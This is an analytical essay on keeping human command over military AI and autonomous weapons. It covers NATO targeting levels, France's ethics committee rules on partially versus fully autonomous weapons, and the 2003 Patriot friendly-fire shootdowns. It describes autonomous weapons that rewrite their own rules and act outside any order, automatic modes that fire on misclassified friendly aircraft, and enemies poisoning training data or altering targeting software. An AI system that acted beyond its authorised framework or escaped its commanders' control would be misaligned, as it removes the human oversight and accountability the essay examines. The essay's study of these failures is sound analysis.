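# The human chain of command in military AI, from the front-line soldier to the head of state

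## What a chain of command does and how machines can break it

A chain of command is the line of authority in an armed force, from the political leaders who decide on war down to the people who fight it. NDU Press (2017) describes the American chain as a web of appointed commanders connecting the President to the lowest privates, seamen and airmen. A chain of command lets a government direct a very large number of armed people. It also lets anyone find out afterwards who ordered a particular shot and who has to answer for it.

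Armed forces are giving software a growing share of the work in the chain of command, through two kinds of system. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The user "does not choose, or even know, the specific target(s)", or exactly when and where the weapon will strike, according to a 2021 International Committee of the Red Cross position quoted in *Transcending the fog of war*. Some governments define the term more narrowly. The French Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (French Ministry of Defence, 2021) applies it only to weapons that can change their own rules of operation and act without a commander's assessment of the situation. A decision-support system gathers data and proposes targets or plans, but it does not fire weapons and formally leaves the decision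 to a person. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, lists logistics, recruitment, intelligence and targeting among the tasks for which militaries want such software.

### What passes down and what comes back up

A chain of command passes authority down from senior to junior commanders. According to the Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024), a manual for its officers, a 1903 statute gives command of the forces to one officer, the Chief of the Defence Force, who assigns parts of it to other commanders. Commanders also pass down their intent, a short statement of what an operation is for, how they mean to carry it out, and what situation should exist when it ends. Subordinates who know the intent can still act sensibly when the plan fails.

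Orders also carry limits. The law of armed conflict applies to every mission. The rules of engagement, which are orders stating when, where and against whom a force may use its weapons, add further limits.

Chains of command differ in how much freedom they give subordinates. Under mission command, a leader states the purpose of a mission and lets subordinates choose how to achieve it. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* (Simonetti and Tripodi, 2020) credits much of the idea to the nineteenth-century Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke the Elder, who gave his commanders general directives instead of detailed orders because the battlefield had grown too large for one person to run. The Australian Defence Force calls the opposite approach prescriptive command, in which subordinates must strictly follow detailed instructions. It prefers mission command but expects tighter control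 where a miscalculation could be disastrous, and usually in offensive cyber operations.

Subordinates send situation reports, requests and doubts back up the chain. Australian officers must "back-brief" their superiors, or explain what they have understood and intend to do. If they neglect this, the manual warns, the commander may imagine a different battle from the one the subordinate is fighting. Subordinates can also change a commander's plan. When planning the attack on the French village of Hamel in 1918, the Australian general John Monash wanted to open with tanks. His subordinates wanted the infantry to lead behind a moving artillery barrage, with the tanks in support. Monash thought either would work and took their version, then went to see battalion commanders three levels below him to make sure they understood it.

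Responsibility also passes up the chain. A commander who delegates remains fully accountable for what the unit does, even without having known of it or been at fault. After a 2017 raid in Yemen killed an American serviceman and caused civilian casualties, the head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, testified publicly that he was responsible for the mission. In the gravest cases, superiors can also be criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, a doctrine known as command responsibility.

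### One air strike, level by level

Suppose that NATO plans to bomb an enemy airfield. NATO's *AJP-3.9*, the alliance's targeting doctrine, lays out who may decide what.

The North Atlantic Council, made up of representatives of NATO's member states, decides whether to launch an operation. It sets the objectives, approves the rules of engagement and authorises a level of collateral damage, meaning unintended harm to civilians and their property. It also approves "target sets", which are broad classes such as air defences or military supplies, but it does not normally choose individual targets, such as a particular airfield.

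Below the Council, the Supreme Allied Commander Europe turns this political guidance into military direction. The commander proposes the target sets and passes the collateral-damage limit down, but may keep part of that authority. If a target exceeds what the next level down may approve, the commander approves it, rejects it, or refers it to the Council.

The commander of the joint task force runs the campaign. Analysts on the staff work out what the airfield does for the enemy. A board checks that the target is lawful, fits the rules of engagement and serves the objectives. Specialists choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians. The commander then approves a prioritised list of targets, which is the formal order to strike.

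One level further down, the air component commander chooses the aircraft, timing and precautions, and may have delegated authority to approve certain targets alone. Finally, the crew find the airfield, confirm it, and release the weapon, or withhold it if what they see no longer fits the order. Each contributing country also checks targets through a national representative, who refers any that exceed that government's limits back to the capital.

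Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, studied the targeting process through documents, exercises and conversations with more than fifty practitioners. She counts six phases: the commander's guidance, target development, choice of means, the commander's decision, mission planning and execution, and assessment, which feeds back into the guidance. Nobody fires a weapon until the fifth phase. She suggests that intelligence staff do roughly 85 to 90 per cent of the targeting work. The person who releases the weapon decides last, after other people have made most of the decisions that determine what it will hit.

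A single country's chain is shorter. On the afternoon of 27 February 2026, President Trump's final order to attack Iran went through the secretary of war to Central Command, where Admiral Brad Cooper had army, naval and air commanders under him. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, read out the order at a briefing (transcript in Iran Watch, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, 2026): "Operation Epic Fury is approved. No aborts. Good luck". The order set off strikes on more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, too fast for any commander to reconsider each target. Caine said the target set had taken months and in some cases years of planning, so whether every target was properly reviewed depends on how that planning was done.

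The American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 shows the bottom of the chain more clearly. The President directed it, according to the U.S. Army's *'Historically successful' strike on Iranian nuclear site* (2025), and B-2 bombers dropped a dozen very large bombs on one enrichment plant. Caine (2025) told reporters that the main strike force was seven of these bombers, each with two people aboard, flying with minimal communications.

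### Delegating authority and assigning tasks

A task force commander who lets the air commander approve certain targets is delegating authority. The French committee uses a military glossary's definition, in which a commander gives a lower commander "a clearly determined part of his authority". The lower commander then decides and acts in the superior's name, and both answer for the result.

Now suppose the same commander sends a weapon to search a strip of coast for missile boats for two hours and attack any it finds. This is assignment of tasks, in which the commander assesses the situation and then gives the machine work to compute and carry out, such as identifying, classifying and engaging targets. The commander does not hand over any authority to the machine. The committee insists that the commander first define an employment framework for each mission that sets the target, area, time,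 constraints and rules of engagement.

Delegation and assignment can look alike while everything goes well, since in both cases the commander has stopped attending to the details. The difference shows when the order turns out to be unclear, unlawful or outdated. A subordinate can interpret an unclear order in light of its purpose, or ask what it means. French rules forbid soldiers to carry out an unlawful order. A subordinate can report that the boats are full of refugees, and can go to prison for sinking them anyway. Unlike assignment, delegation therefore adds a person to the chain who answers for what happens. The committee writes that a weapon is a thing and cannot bear responsibility.

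(A designer can of course build a machine to flag a doubtful target, or to stop when its data run short. That is well worth doing. But the stop is a condition that somebody wrote in advance, for situations that somebody foresaw, and a court cannot try the machine if the condition was a bad one.)

Bode thinks the tidy version of this picture is misleading. She finds that American and British planners tend to place the machine beneath the human as a tool and to give each the work it does best. In her account, the capacity to decide is spread across the person and the software, because what the software shows limits what the person can choose. She seems right about how such choices are made, but it doesn't follow that responsibility is spread in the same way, since only the person can stand trial. An officer may have to answer in full for a choice that the software largely shaped, and that mismatch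 underlies several of the failures below.

### Five ways the chain can break

A chain of command is continuous when every use of force can be traced to people who ordered it, understood it and answer for it. France treats this continuity as a matter of principle. Machines can break it in five ways.

1. The act no longer follows from the order. The weapon does something that its employment framework did not cover. A drone that goes on learning during a mission, for example, might begin to treat as targets things that its commander never had in mind. The French committee worries about this kind of learning, and also about one weapon passing another a mission that no commander has approved.

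2. Approval becomes a formality. A person still says yes, but without checking. Picture an officer at the end of a long shift who has seen the software get it right all week and clears the next target on its word. The tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking is called automation bias, and Bode notes that it grows under the pressure and stress typical of war.

3. The communications link fails. Jamming cuts the radio connection to an armed drone just as a ceasefire begins, and the commander cannot call off the attack. Among the remedies that the French committee lists are a device for aborting the manoeuvre and a mechanism that destroys the machine when it loses contact.

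4. Nobody answers for the act. The Phalanx, a gun system that defends warships, can detect, classify and engage an incoming threat without human intervention. If it shot down a harmless aircraft, investigators would have to ask who chose to use it in that place, whether they knew that it could err, whether doctrine allowed it, and whether its designers had documented the risk. Each of these people could point to another.

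5. Someone outside the chain controls what the machine does. An enemy breaks into a weapon's software and alters its targeting, or plants false examples in the data from which it learns. The outsider need not be an enemy. The committee also wants France to keep national control over the design, production and maintenance of critical software, which makes sense if whoever maintains a system can also change it.

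A reader can apply these five tests to any case of military AI. The tests overlap, so a single incident may fail several. For example, it will often seem unfair to blame an officer who approves without looking. These failures also happen without machines. For as long as there have been armies, some soldiers have ignored orders and some staffs have approved plans without checking them, and the Australian manual warns commanders that they will be badly informed if people are afraid to give them bad news. But when people fail in these ways, there is still somebody to question, retrain or punish.

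A chain of command made of people can survive a lost communications link. The Australian Defence Force tells its commanders to assume that communications will fail and to word their orders accordingly. The B-2 crews of June 2025 flew most of the way to Iran with little communication, but each aircraft still held two people who knew what the mission was for. A drone that has lost its link has only its employment framework. If the framework is narrow and conditions have stayed roughly as the commander expected, the chain arguably still holds, much as it does for a torpedo already in the water. That argument becomes harder to defend as the framework widens and the loss of contact lengthens.

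Simonetti and Tripodi worry that leaders who can watch a distant battle in real time will bypass their staffs and undercut the commanders in between, moving units like chess pieces. The chain of command would remain formally intact, because the order would still come from someone entitled to give it. But fewer people would be able to question the order on its way down, so it would be more likely to be approved without real scrutiny.

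### Why a human in the loop does not settle the matter

Politicians who want to reassure the public about military AI often promise to keep "a human in the loop". DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, treats "the loop" as a general label for a decision process and notes how readily legislators use the term; one US congressman asked for "a very strong human in the loop". Bode gives the usual distinctions. A human in the loop must authorise each release of force. A human on the loop supervises a system that can fire by itself, and may have a short time to veto an attack. With humans off the loop, the system finds and attacks targets without human involvement or oversight.

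These terms describe where a person sits at the end of the process, but not what that person knows, how long they have, or whether a refusal would change anything. Bode borrows the word "ornamental" for a human who appears to be in control but has no real effect on the decision. The terms also draw attention away from earlier stages. If Ekelhof is right that the real selection of targets happens during target development, then an operator who approves a strike at the last moment is mostly ratifying work that other people, and increasingly software, did weeks before.

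All five breaks can happen with a human in the loop. The operator may approve one target, and the weapon may then switch to another. The operator may approve everything. The link may drop a second after approval, so that nobody can withdraw it. An inquiry may blame a junior operator who had no means of knowing better, without examining the people who chose and tuned the system. The operator may also carefully check a screen that an intruder has falsified.

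The chain may also hold with nobody in the loop at the moment of firing, though this is less obvious. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argues that armed forces could lawfully use weapons that perform targeting tasks without direct human input in many situations, provided that they follow steps like NATO's and that people still make the critical decisions about when and how to use the system. On this view, people exercise their judgement before launch, when they set the framework. The argument seems sound, but it depends heavily on the commander being able to predict what the weapon will do within that framework. That was often a fair assumption with older automatic weapons, but it is much less reliable with machine learning. The French committee points out that the correlations such systems find are mostly meaningless to humans, so their results can be hard to explain. A commander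 who cannot explain what a weapon did has a weak basis for predicting what it will do next.

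## France's principle that the chain of command must be continuous

French legislators and the defence ministry's ethics advisers judge a weapon acceptable if a commander can still stop it or give it new orders, even if the commander cannot predict exactly what it will do. In *Rapport d'information sur les systèmes d'armes létaux autonomes*, de Ganay and Gouttefarde (2020) write that armed forces want neither Rambo nor Terminator in their ranks. The two members of the National Assembly reported in July 2020, after nearly seven months of work and about thirty hearings.

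In this comparison, Rambo is a soldier who fights as he likes and ignores his rules of engagement, and Terminator is a fully autonomous machine. Commanders object to both because neither takes orders. The two rapporteurs therefore call it a fundamental rule of military engagement that a commander can retake control of a machine at any time, to give new orders, cancel old ones or set new rules. The specialists they heard could imagine a weapon without that feature being used only in a terrorist attack or in a retreat where an army leaves armed machines behind to slow its pursuers, much as it might lay mines.

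Thierry Berthier, a researcher associated with the Saint-Cyr military academy, gave the rapporteurs a scale of automation for armed systems.

| Level | What the machine does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Carries out remote commands | Steers, aims and fires |
| 1 | Copies the operator's movements and aim | Fires, and the machine fires too |
| 2 | Finds its own path and suggests targets | Picks the targets and authorises fire |
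| 3 | Moves by itself and proposes a target | Authorises fire |
| 4 | Selects a target and fires | Can deactivate the machine and retake control |
| 5 | Selects a target and fires | Can stop the machine only by destroying it |

De Ganay and Gouttefarde count only level 5 as a lethal autonomous weapon, and they concluded that none existed. But they also define such a weapon as one that chooses and engages targets alone in a changing environment, which seems to include level 4 machines. They write that a commander may never leave the firing decision to an autonomous system, yet they mention without objection that the combat systems on French warships have an automatic mode for missile defence, which reassigns weapons and fires within a fraction of a second. Those systems follow a fixed program, which is presumably why they don't count them as autonomous. The requirement that a person be able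 to retake control of the machine is consistent with all these passages.

### What France renounces and what it allows

The defence minister had meanwhile put the question to a new Defence Ethics Committee, whose eighteen members included retired generals, jurists, a neurologist and an aerospace engineer. The French Ministry of Defence published the committee's opinion in April 2021. The committee sorts weapons mainly by how their rules can change once a mission has begun.

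Fully autonomous weapons, which can rewrite their own rules and act without a commander's assessment, are forbidden. The government had already renounced their use. The committee also wants France to refuse to make or export them, but to let French researchers study how to defeat them.

A partially autonomous weapon is one to which commanders may assign tasks, including engaging a target, within limits of time and space. It must have safeguards against failure, against misuse, and against commanders who stop assessing the situation and reporting on it. The committee accepts these weapons largely because people have very little time to respond to a missile flying at more than five times the speed of sound, or to a swarm of small drones. *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* (Jeangène Vilmer, 2021), written by a member of the committee, names existing weapons that might belong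 in this category. They include the American drone warship Sea Hunter and two loitering munitions, the Israeli Harop and the Turkish Kargu-2, which circle over an area until they find something to attack.

The first reason the committee gives for renouncing full autonomy is that it would "break the chain of command". The committee does not argue for this claim. Its second reason, for which it cites sources, is that fully autonomous weapons would contradict a constitutional principle.

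### From a town councillor to an armed drone

Four articles of the French constitution divide authority over the armed forces. Under Articles 5 and 15, the President guarantees national independence and the integrity of the territory, and is commander-in-chief. Under Articles 20 and 21, the government has the armed forces at its disposal and the Prime Minister is responsible for national defence. The Constitutional Council, the court that checks French laws against the constitution, concludes from these articles together that the government decides on the use of armed force, under the President's authority, and so must have the forces freely at its disposal.

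In a footnote, the committee cites two Constitutional Council decisions for this principle, neither of which concerns weapons. The Council's own commentary on the earlier one, *Commentaire Décision n° 2014-432 QPC du 28 novembre 2014*, gives the facts of the case. In March 2014, voters in Garat, in western France, elected a career navy man to their municipal council. The law barred serving members of the forces from that office, and when he did not choose between his two roles in time, a court annulled his election. In *Decision no. 2014-432 QPC of 28 November 2014*, the Council wrote that soldiers who hold elected office must not impair the free disposal of the armed forces, but it struck down the ban for municipal councils as far too broad and kept it for departmental ones.

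Three months later the judges heard a challenge to *arrêts*, a disciplinary penalty that can restrict a soldier's movements for up to sixty days. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2014-450 QPC du 27 février 2015* upheld the penalty. This time the judges expressly called free disposal a principle, and held that it entails limiting some of the rights that other citizens enjoy. The idea behind it is much older. A history of French rules on soldiers' unions, published by Vie publique, treats the neutrality of the armed forces as a necessary consequence of their subordination. Bernard Pêcheur, who chaired the ethics committee, would have known this law well, since he led an official study in 2014 on European rulings about soldiers' associations, according to a ministerial reply published by the Assemblée nationale.

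Applying Garat to an armed drone requires further argument. The Council was dealing with people who might become unavailable or disobedient, and it weighed the government's needs against their rights. A weapon has no rights to weigh, so if the principle applies to weapons at all, it should apply with more force. One objection is that a government that freely chooses to launch a self-modifying weapon is already disposing of its forces freely. The best answer is that free disposal covers more than the launch, because a government that can start an attack but cannot halt it when the enemy accepts a truce has lost part of its control for as long as the weapon runs. This answer seems right, but it goes beyond anything in the two decisions.

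Continuity of the chain of command has an even weaker legal basis. Article 5 concerns the continuity of the state, and the judges did not discuss the chain of command by name in either decision. The committee calls only free disposal "constitutional" and lists continuity as a second principle. The two are connected if continuity is the means to free disposal, because ministers control the armed forces only if their orders reach the front line and reports from the front line reach them.

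### Reconstructing the break

With that link in place, the committee's definitions supply most of the missing argument.

1. The government decides to use force, and it acts through orders.
2. No order covers every circumstance. At each level, somebody with authority assesses the situation and works out what the order requires there.
3. If a weapon's software can rewrite its rules on targets, the weapon may attack something that no order covers. A definition from the French joint doctrine centre, which the committee appends, describes a fully autonomous system as having no relationship of subordination with the chain of command.
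4. No commander has assessed the situation before the attack, so nobody has filled the gap between the order and the act.
5. If no report of the new rules goes up the chain, superiors cannot approve them, countermand them or explain them afterwards.

The attack can then be traced to whoever switched the weapon on, but not to anyone who ordered that attack or understood why it happened.

Steps 3 and 4 alone would imply that much ordinary military practice breaks the chain of command. Under mission command, a lieutenant may drop the plan and attack a different hill without asking anyone, and the chain holds because the lieutenant has delegated authority and answers for its use. So the argument also needs the committee's premise that a weapon, being a thing, cannot answer for anything. That premise distinguishes a self-modifying weapon from a subordinate who takes a lot of initiative.

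Step 5 is the least secure. The committee's definition of the weapons it permits lists reporting as a duty of commanders, but its definition of the weapons it rejects does not mention reporting. An engineer could build a self-modifying weapon that accurately transmitted every change to its rules. This would help an investigator a great deal, but it would not restore the chain of command if the weapon had already fired under the new rules. If the weapon instead waited for an officer to approve each change, the committee would presumably call it partially autonomous. Much of the difference between the forbidden weapon and the permitted one therefore depends on whether an officer approves the change before the weapon fires.

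### Six drones in a valley

The committee's guidelines 5 to 8 deal with the continuity of the chain of command. For example, a colonel with six partially autonomous drones might have to clear a valley where the enemy hides rocket launchers.

Before take-off, the colonel sets the employment framework that guideline 6 requires for every mission. The drones may attack only rocket launchers, in an area ten kilometres by six, between two and four in the morning, and never within 500 metres of the village. The rules of engagement in force also apply. The drones must be unable to depart from the framework or the rules unless the chain of command intervenes.

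At 2.20 a drone destroys a launcher. Under guideline 5, the command must evaluate the consequences of every lethal action, so an officer studies the images to see what the drone hit. Ten minutes later headquarters decides that fuel trucks matter more than launchers. Guideline 5 also allows only the chain of command to change targets or cancel the mission. The software may already rank the trucks higher, but the drones do not attack them until the colonel changes the order.

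At 2.50 a launcher leaves the box and prepares to fire on a French camp. Under guideline 7, which covers this urgent case, the chain of command must receive an alert, and someone in it must explicitly validate a new employment framework. The colonel extends the box by two kilometres for ten minutes, and a drone follows the launcher out.

Soon afterwards another drone runs low on fuel and passes its target to a neighbour. Guideline 8 allows this because the target lies within the original framework. If the first drone had instead instructed its neighbour to follow a suspicious car into the village, the colonel would have had to approve the instruction first.

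At 3.20 the enemy jams the radio. The French Ministry of Defence lists several means of keeping or regaining control, including constant communication, geographical tracking of each machine, and orders that arrive by two different routes, but most of them need a working link. If a link fails by accident, the joint doctrine centre requires the machine to comply strictly with the last framework it received, which may include a return to base or a switch to standby. The drones turn around if the colonel included a return to base. Otherwise they keep hunting launchers until four o'clock, even if a ceasefire begins at 3.30. They would still be following their last orders, but the colonel could no longer cancel the mission. Guideline 5 assumes that cancelling is always possible. The self-destruction mechanism on the committee's list would end the mission by destroying the drones. A careful commander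 would probably spend more time on the lost-link instruction than on any other part of the framework.

The mission also shows what guideline 7 leaves undecided. The colonel might have twenty seconds to validate the larger box, and the committee does not specify how much the officer must see first or which rank may approve. It expects superiors to want tighter control because these weapons are complicated, but it leaves the degree of control to the command. One officer can perhaps give six drones real attention, but with sixty drones and a dozen alerts a minute, the same officer would just be clicking "yes". The chain of command would then be broken because approval had become a formality.

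### How much the renunciation excludes

France gives up very little by renouncing fully autonomous weapons. De Ganay and Gouttefarde found that such weapons did not exist and that the forces had no operational interest in them. According to a footnote in the 2021 opinion, some experts consider a system that can modify its own programming a contradiction in terms, since a person would have had to program that ability.

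Jeangène Vilmer puts the objection squarely: France may have defined autonomous weapons as "something nobody ever wanted" and thereby made the realistic kind respectable. He calls this a legitimate concern. His reply is that the committee meant to bring some rigour to the debate, that autonomy comes by degrees, and that partially autonomous weapons still have to earn their legitimacy by meeting conditions. The last point is a fair one, because the guidelines would constrain a real colonel with real drones far more than the renunciation does. His appeal to the committee's intentions helps less. A minister can tell the public that France will never have killer robots, and be telling the truth, while the navy buys a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself. The Red Cross would call that weapon autonomous, and the committee's own appendix concedes that such a weapon could be "semi-autonomous"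 in French doctrine. (France has defended its narrow definition in the UN talks on these weapons.)

French leaders have also described the line differently from the committee. Jeangène Vilmer quotes President Macron saying in 2018 that a human being has to "give the green light", because somebody must take responsibility. If Macron meant that a human must approve each shot, the committee already permits more than he did, since commanders may assign engagement itself to the machine. If he meant that a human must approve the mission and its limits, the two positions agree, but most listeners would have thought he was promising more.

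In paragraph 55 of the opinion, the committee explains that only a fully autonomous weapon can go beyond its specifications, but adds that it cannot rule out "exceptional cases" in which overriding them would bring an operational advantage and be acceptable to command. It gives no example, so the passage can be read in two ways. On the milder reading, it describes cases like the colonel at 2.50, who approves a larger box because a launcher has escaped. On the more worrying reading, engineers could build an override into a weapon in advance, for use when the advantage is large enough. Guideline 6 ought to exclude the second reading, since it bars a weapon from having any capacity to leave its framework on its own. But the committee concludes from paragraph 55 that technical and organisational safeguards must mark the border between permitted and forbidden weapons.

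The line between partially and fully autonomous weapons is therefore thinner than the names suggest. In paragraph 118 the committee accepts that a partially autonomous weapon may carry learning software that can change its own rules, or another weapon's, during a mission, but it insists that the chain of command still prevails. Both categories can include such software. They differ in whether something reliably stops the changed rules from taking the weapon outside its framework, and an engineer would have to demonstrate that for each weapon, under jamming and attack. The committee seems aware of the difficulty, since it suggests using machine learning between missions, when people can control the data and check the changes.

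### Software that only advises

The committee's largest omission in 2021 was decision-support systems, which it deliberately left out because it reasoned that software that identifies or classifies targets for a human decision is not lethal in itself. It acknowledged that such software raises ethical questions and left them for later work. But automation bias, one of the dangers it described for weapons, applies at least as much to software that only makes suggestions.

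The committee addressed the subject in January 2025, in the French defense ministry's *Opinion on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies by the French Armed Forces*. Most of its examples are modest. One system, DeMAIA, monitors six cameras on an armoured vehicle, more than the crew can keep up with, and draws a red rectangle around people or equipment up to three kilometres away. But the list of possible uses follows targeting support with "or even targeting", and it extends planning support and combat decision support in the same way, so the uses range from advising people to making decisions.

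Two of its nine principles keep the central duties from the 2021 definitions. Principle 8 says that people may find the software's input useful or even necessary, but their decisions must depend on the context and remain subordinate to the commander's assessment of the situation. Principle 9 says that people should decide at the level best placed to assess the situation and must report their decisions to higher authority. A vehicle commander who fires at something in a red rectangle therefore has to judge what is there and report the decision to a superior. Principle 9 makes reporting up the chain a separate, explicit requirement, which the earlier opinion mostly left implied.

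Guideline 9 calls for clear chains of responsibility for command, control and execution, whatever functions the software performs. Guideline 10 extends the list of people with defined responsibilities to manufacturers, programmers and the annotators who label training data. This is sensible, since a mislabelled picture can lead a crew to target the wrong vehicle. But after a disaster, it could also give each person on the list more people to blame. In 2021 the committee had asked for a map of who is responsible for what in each weapon, and had warned that the map must not be a prediction of what a court would decide. With a written map, investigators would at least have a list of people to start with.

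The 2025 opinion says that commanders and operators must keep the right to decide differently from the system's result, based on their own assessment, experience, intuition or discussion with their staff. The committee wants the armed forces to recognise doubts about a result as legitimate, and says that a commander who has doubts should check the result whenever possible. It also says that military schools must keep teaching basic skills so that soldiers can fight without the software.

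This right would protect a chain of command against approval by habit if officers use it, but the same opinion gives reasons to think they often won't. In a fast fight, the committee wants the software to offer reliable "instinctive solutions" to a decision-maker with cognitive overload, and it lets commanders automate more as the fighting intensifies. An overloaded officer is less able to question a recommendation. The opinion also doesn't settle what happens to a captain who overrules the software and turns out to be wrong, and junior officers will watch closely how such a case is handled.

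### Criticism in 2026

In *Tuer sans décider*, Moudden (2026), an information-systems engineer outside the armed forces, attacks the whole approach. *Tuer sans décider* is about states in general and does not discuss the ethics committee, but its criticisms apply well enough to France. Moudden argues that states declare in their doctrines that a human being must take the lethal decision, then buy weapons that make this less true every year. Moudden blames competition more than cynicism, because whoever waits for an operator to approve each shot expects to lose to an enemy who doesn't. Promotions add to the pressure, according to Moudden, because programme managers rise by delivering on time, while analysts who doubt a programme get a reputation for timidity.

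Moudden also argues that when a system's design removes the responsible person, only institutions can restore one, not better software. This is a strong objection to self-destruct mechanisms and emergency switches if a government relies on them alone. It is a weaker objection to guidelines 9 and 10, which would be institutional measures if the ministry enforced them, though the committee can only advise. Moudden probably also overstates the responsibility vacuum. Jeangène Vilmer accepts that autonomy makes responsibility harder to establish, but cites the lawyer Marco Sassòli's view that it does not break the causal chain by which a court attributes an act. The colonel who launched six drones with a careless framework can still be questioned.

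A harder criticism for France to answer is that it is difficult to prove how much autonomy a weapon had in an attack. In March 2020, a Turkish-made loitering munition may have pursued and attacked retreating fighters in Libya without an operator's approval. UN experts described the episode in 2021, but the manufacturer denied that its weapon selects targets alone, and nobody has established what happened. Moudden's explanation is that a weapon looks the same in autonomous mode as it does under manual control, since the difference lies in a few lines of code. The French categories also depend on such code. France could address part of this problem itself, because its ethics committee wants every critical function to go through a qualification process that supports later investigation. An investigator with those records might well work out which rules a drone was following, but a foreign government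 whose soldiers it had killed would have to rely on France's account.

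## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

The US Army had already automated its Patriot air-defence batteries because of short reaction times, the same argument the French committee later accepted. The invasion of Iraq in 2003 tested that argument. On 22 March a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado over Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April another destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, in central Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

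The batteries did well against enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. Patriot units engaged all nine, with eight successes and one probable success. But two of the eleven American engagements were against friendly aircraft.

### How the software's label gave a crew authority

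A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station where a small crew watches the screens. The battery normally answers to a battalion headquarters, and an Air Force authority gives permission to fire.

The software sorts objects the radar detects into classes, such as aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions. It classifies each object by its flight profile and its response to an electronic challenge called identification friend or foe (IFF). A friendly aircraft should answer the challenge automatically with a code.

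Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience in Army air defence, describes Patriot's two operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only after an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, and operators have few other ways to influence it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was much less to mistake for a missile. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. The Army's attitude changed after crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Hawley warned about the dangers in a 1992 paper but could not persuade the Army's developers and trainers.

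In 2003 the batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles and had no general task of shooting at aircraft. Their rules of engagement also let them fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. The label on the screen therefore largely determined what a crew could do without asking anyone. The crew could fire at once if the software labelled an object an anti-radiation missile, but had to leave the same object to others if the software labelled it an aircraft.

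### Four causes of the Tornado's loss

The Tornado was returning from a mission over Iraq and had just begun its descent towards an air base in Kuwait at 2.48 a.m. local time. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They challenged it, got no reply and fired. An RAF board of inquiry concluded that the crew had followed their rules of engagement (British Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, 2004). The main contributory causes it identified broke the chain of command in different ways.

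The classification rules were too broad. They had been programmed to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and a Tornado descending to land matched them. The board thought the rules should have reflected what Iraq was known to have. Commanders had given permission to shoot at missiles attacking the battery, but the software classified a friendly aircraft as one, so the shot went beyond what they had authorized.

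The Tornado's IFF equipment had also failed, probably through a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. Ground crew had tested its encrypted mode before the engines started and found it working. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft shared, so it could not use that mode. The board counted the missing codes as another cause, although a power failure might well have disabled both modes. These IFF failures broke a communications link between the aircraft and the battery, not one within the chain of command.

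The battery's link to its superiors was also weak. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the crew were on their own, not that the machine was running itself. The board believed that the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed if they had had a wider picture of the airspace. Yet they kept their authority to fire in self-defence. Like the B-2 crews of June 2025, they understood their mission, but they relied on the software to identify what was in the sky.

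Finally, the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board says this crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at under ten seconds. They may have measured from different points, but neither explains the difference. The board also found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A crew member could have refused to fire, but nothing in the training encouraged it, so approval had become a formality. Hawley identifies the problem as automation bias, which psychologists have also studied in controlled experiments.

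The crews' trust in the software was also badly suited to a war with many friendly flights and few enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and the Defense Science Board points out that even a very rare error will occur when so many batteries observe so many flights. If the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of the missile symbols would be wrong. An operator could reasonably call such software 99.99 per cent reliable, but would be unwise to fire on the basis of a missile symbol alone.

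### A safeguard that failed

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any battery fired. Batteries therefore put their launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. The system could select a target, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, according to Hawley, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. One battery reported a missile, the battalion's command centre designated it as one, and a second battery concluded that it was being targeted. According to the military summary quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), these reports made everyone "increasingly confident". But the reports only weakly confirmed one another, because both batteries and the command centre were using the same kind of system.

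The officer directing the battle at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, the officer only wanted the batteries to prepare. He did not know, or forgot under pressure, that they were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker, searching for a ballistic missile, found White's aircraft. If this is right, the officer's order caused a launch he did not intend. According to the official summary, however, the command centre ordered the launch, in which case the main failure was approving it without an adequate check. In both versions, the launchers had been put on standby so that nothing could fire until a person acted.

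The battalion had seen false missile tracks before. Riggs (2004) based his television report *Blue On Blue* on his time with the battalion and on sources, some of them unnamed. He describes an employee of Raytheon, which built Patriot, bursting into the operations centre in Kuwait before the invasion and shouting at soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs's television crew that they had nearly brought down a Navy F/A-18. The battalion commander later demanded that a Raytheon representative explain the false tracks. Raytheon did not control the weapon, but officers depended on the company to understand it. An internal Army report found that a battery in Jordan had the same problem before the war, and that nobody had warned the units in Kuwait that were supporting the Marines.

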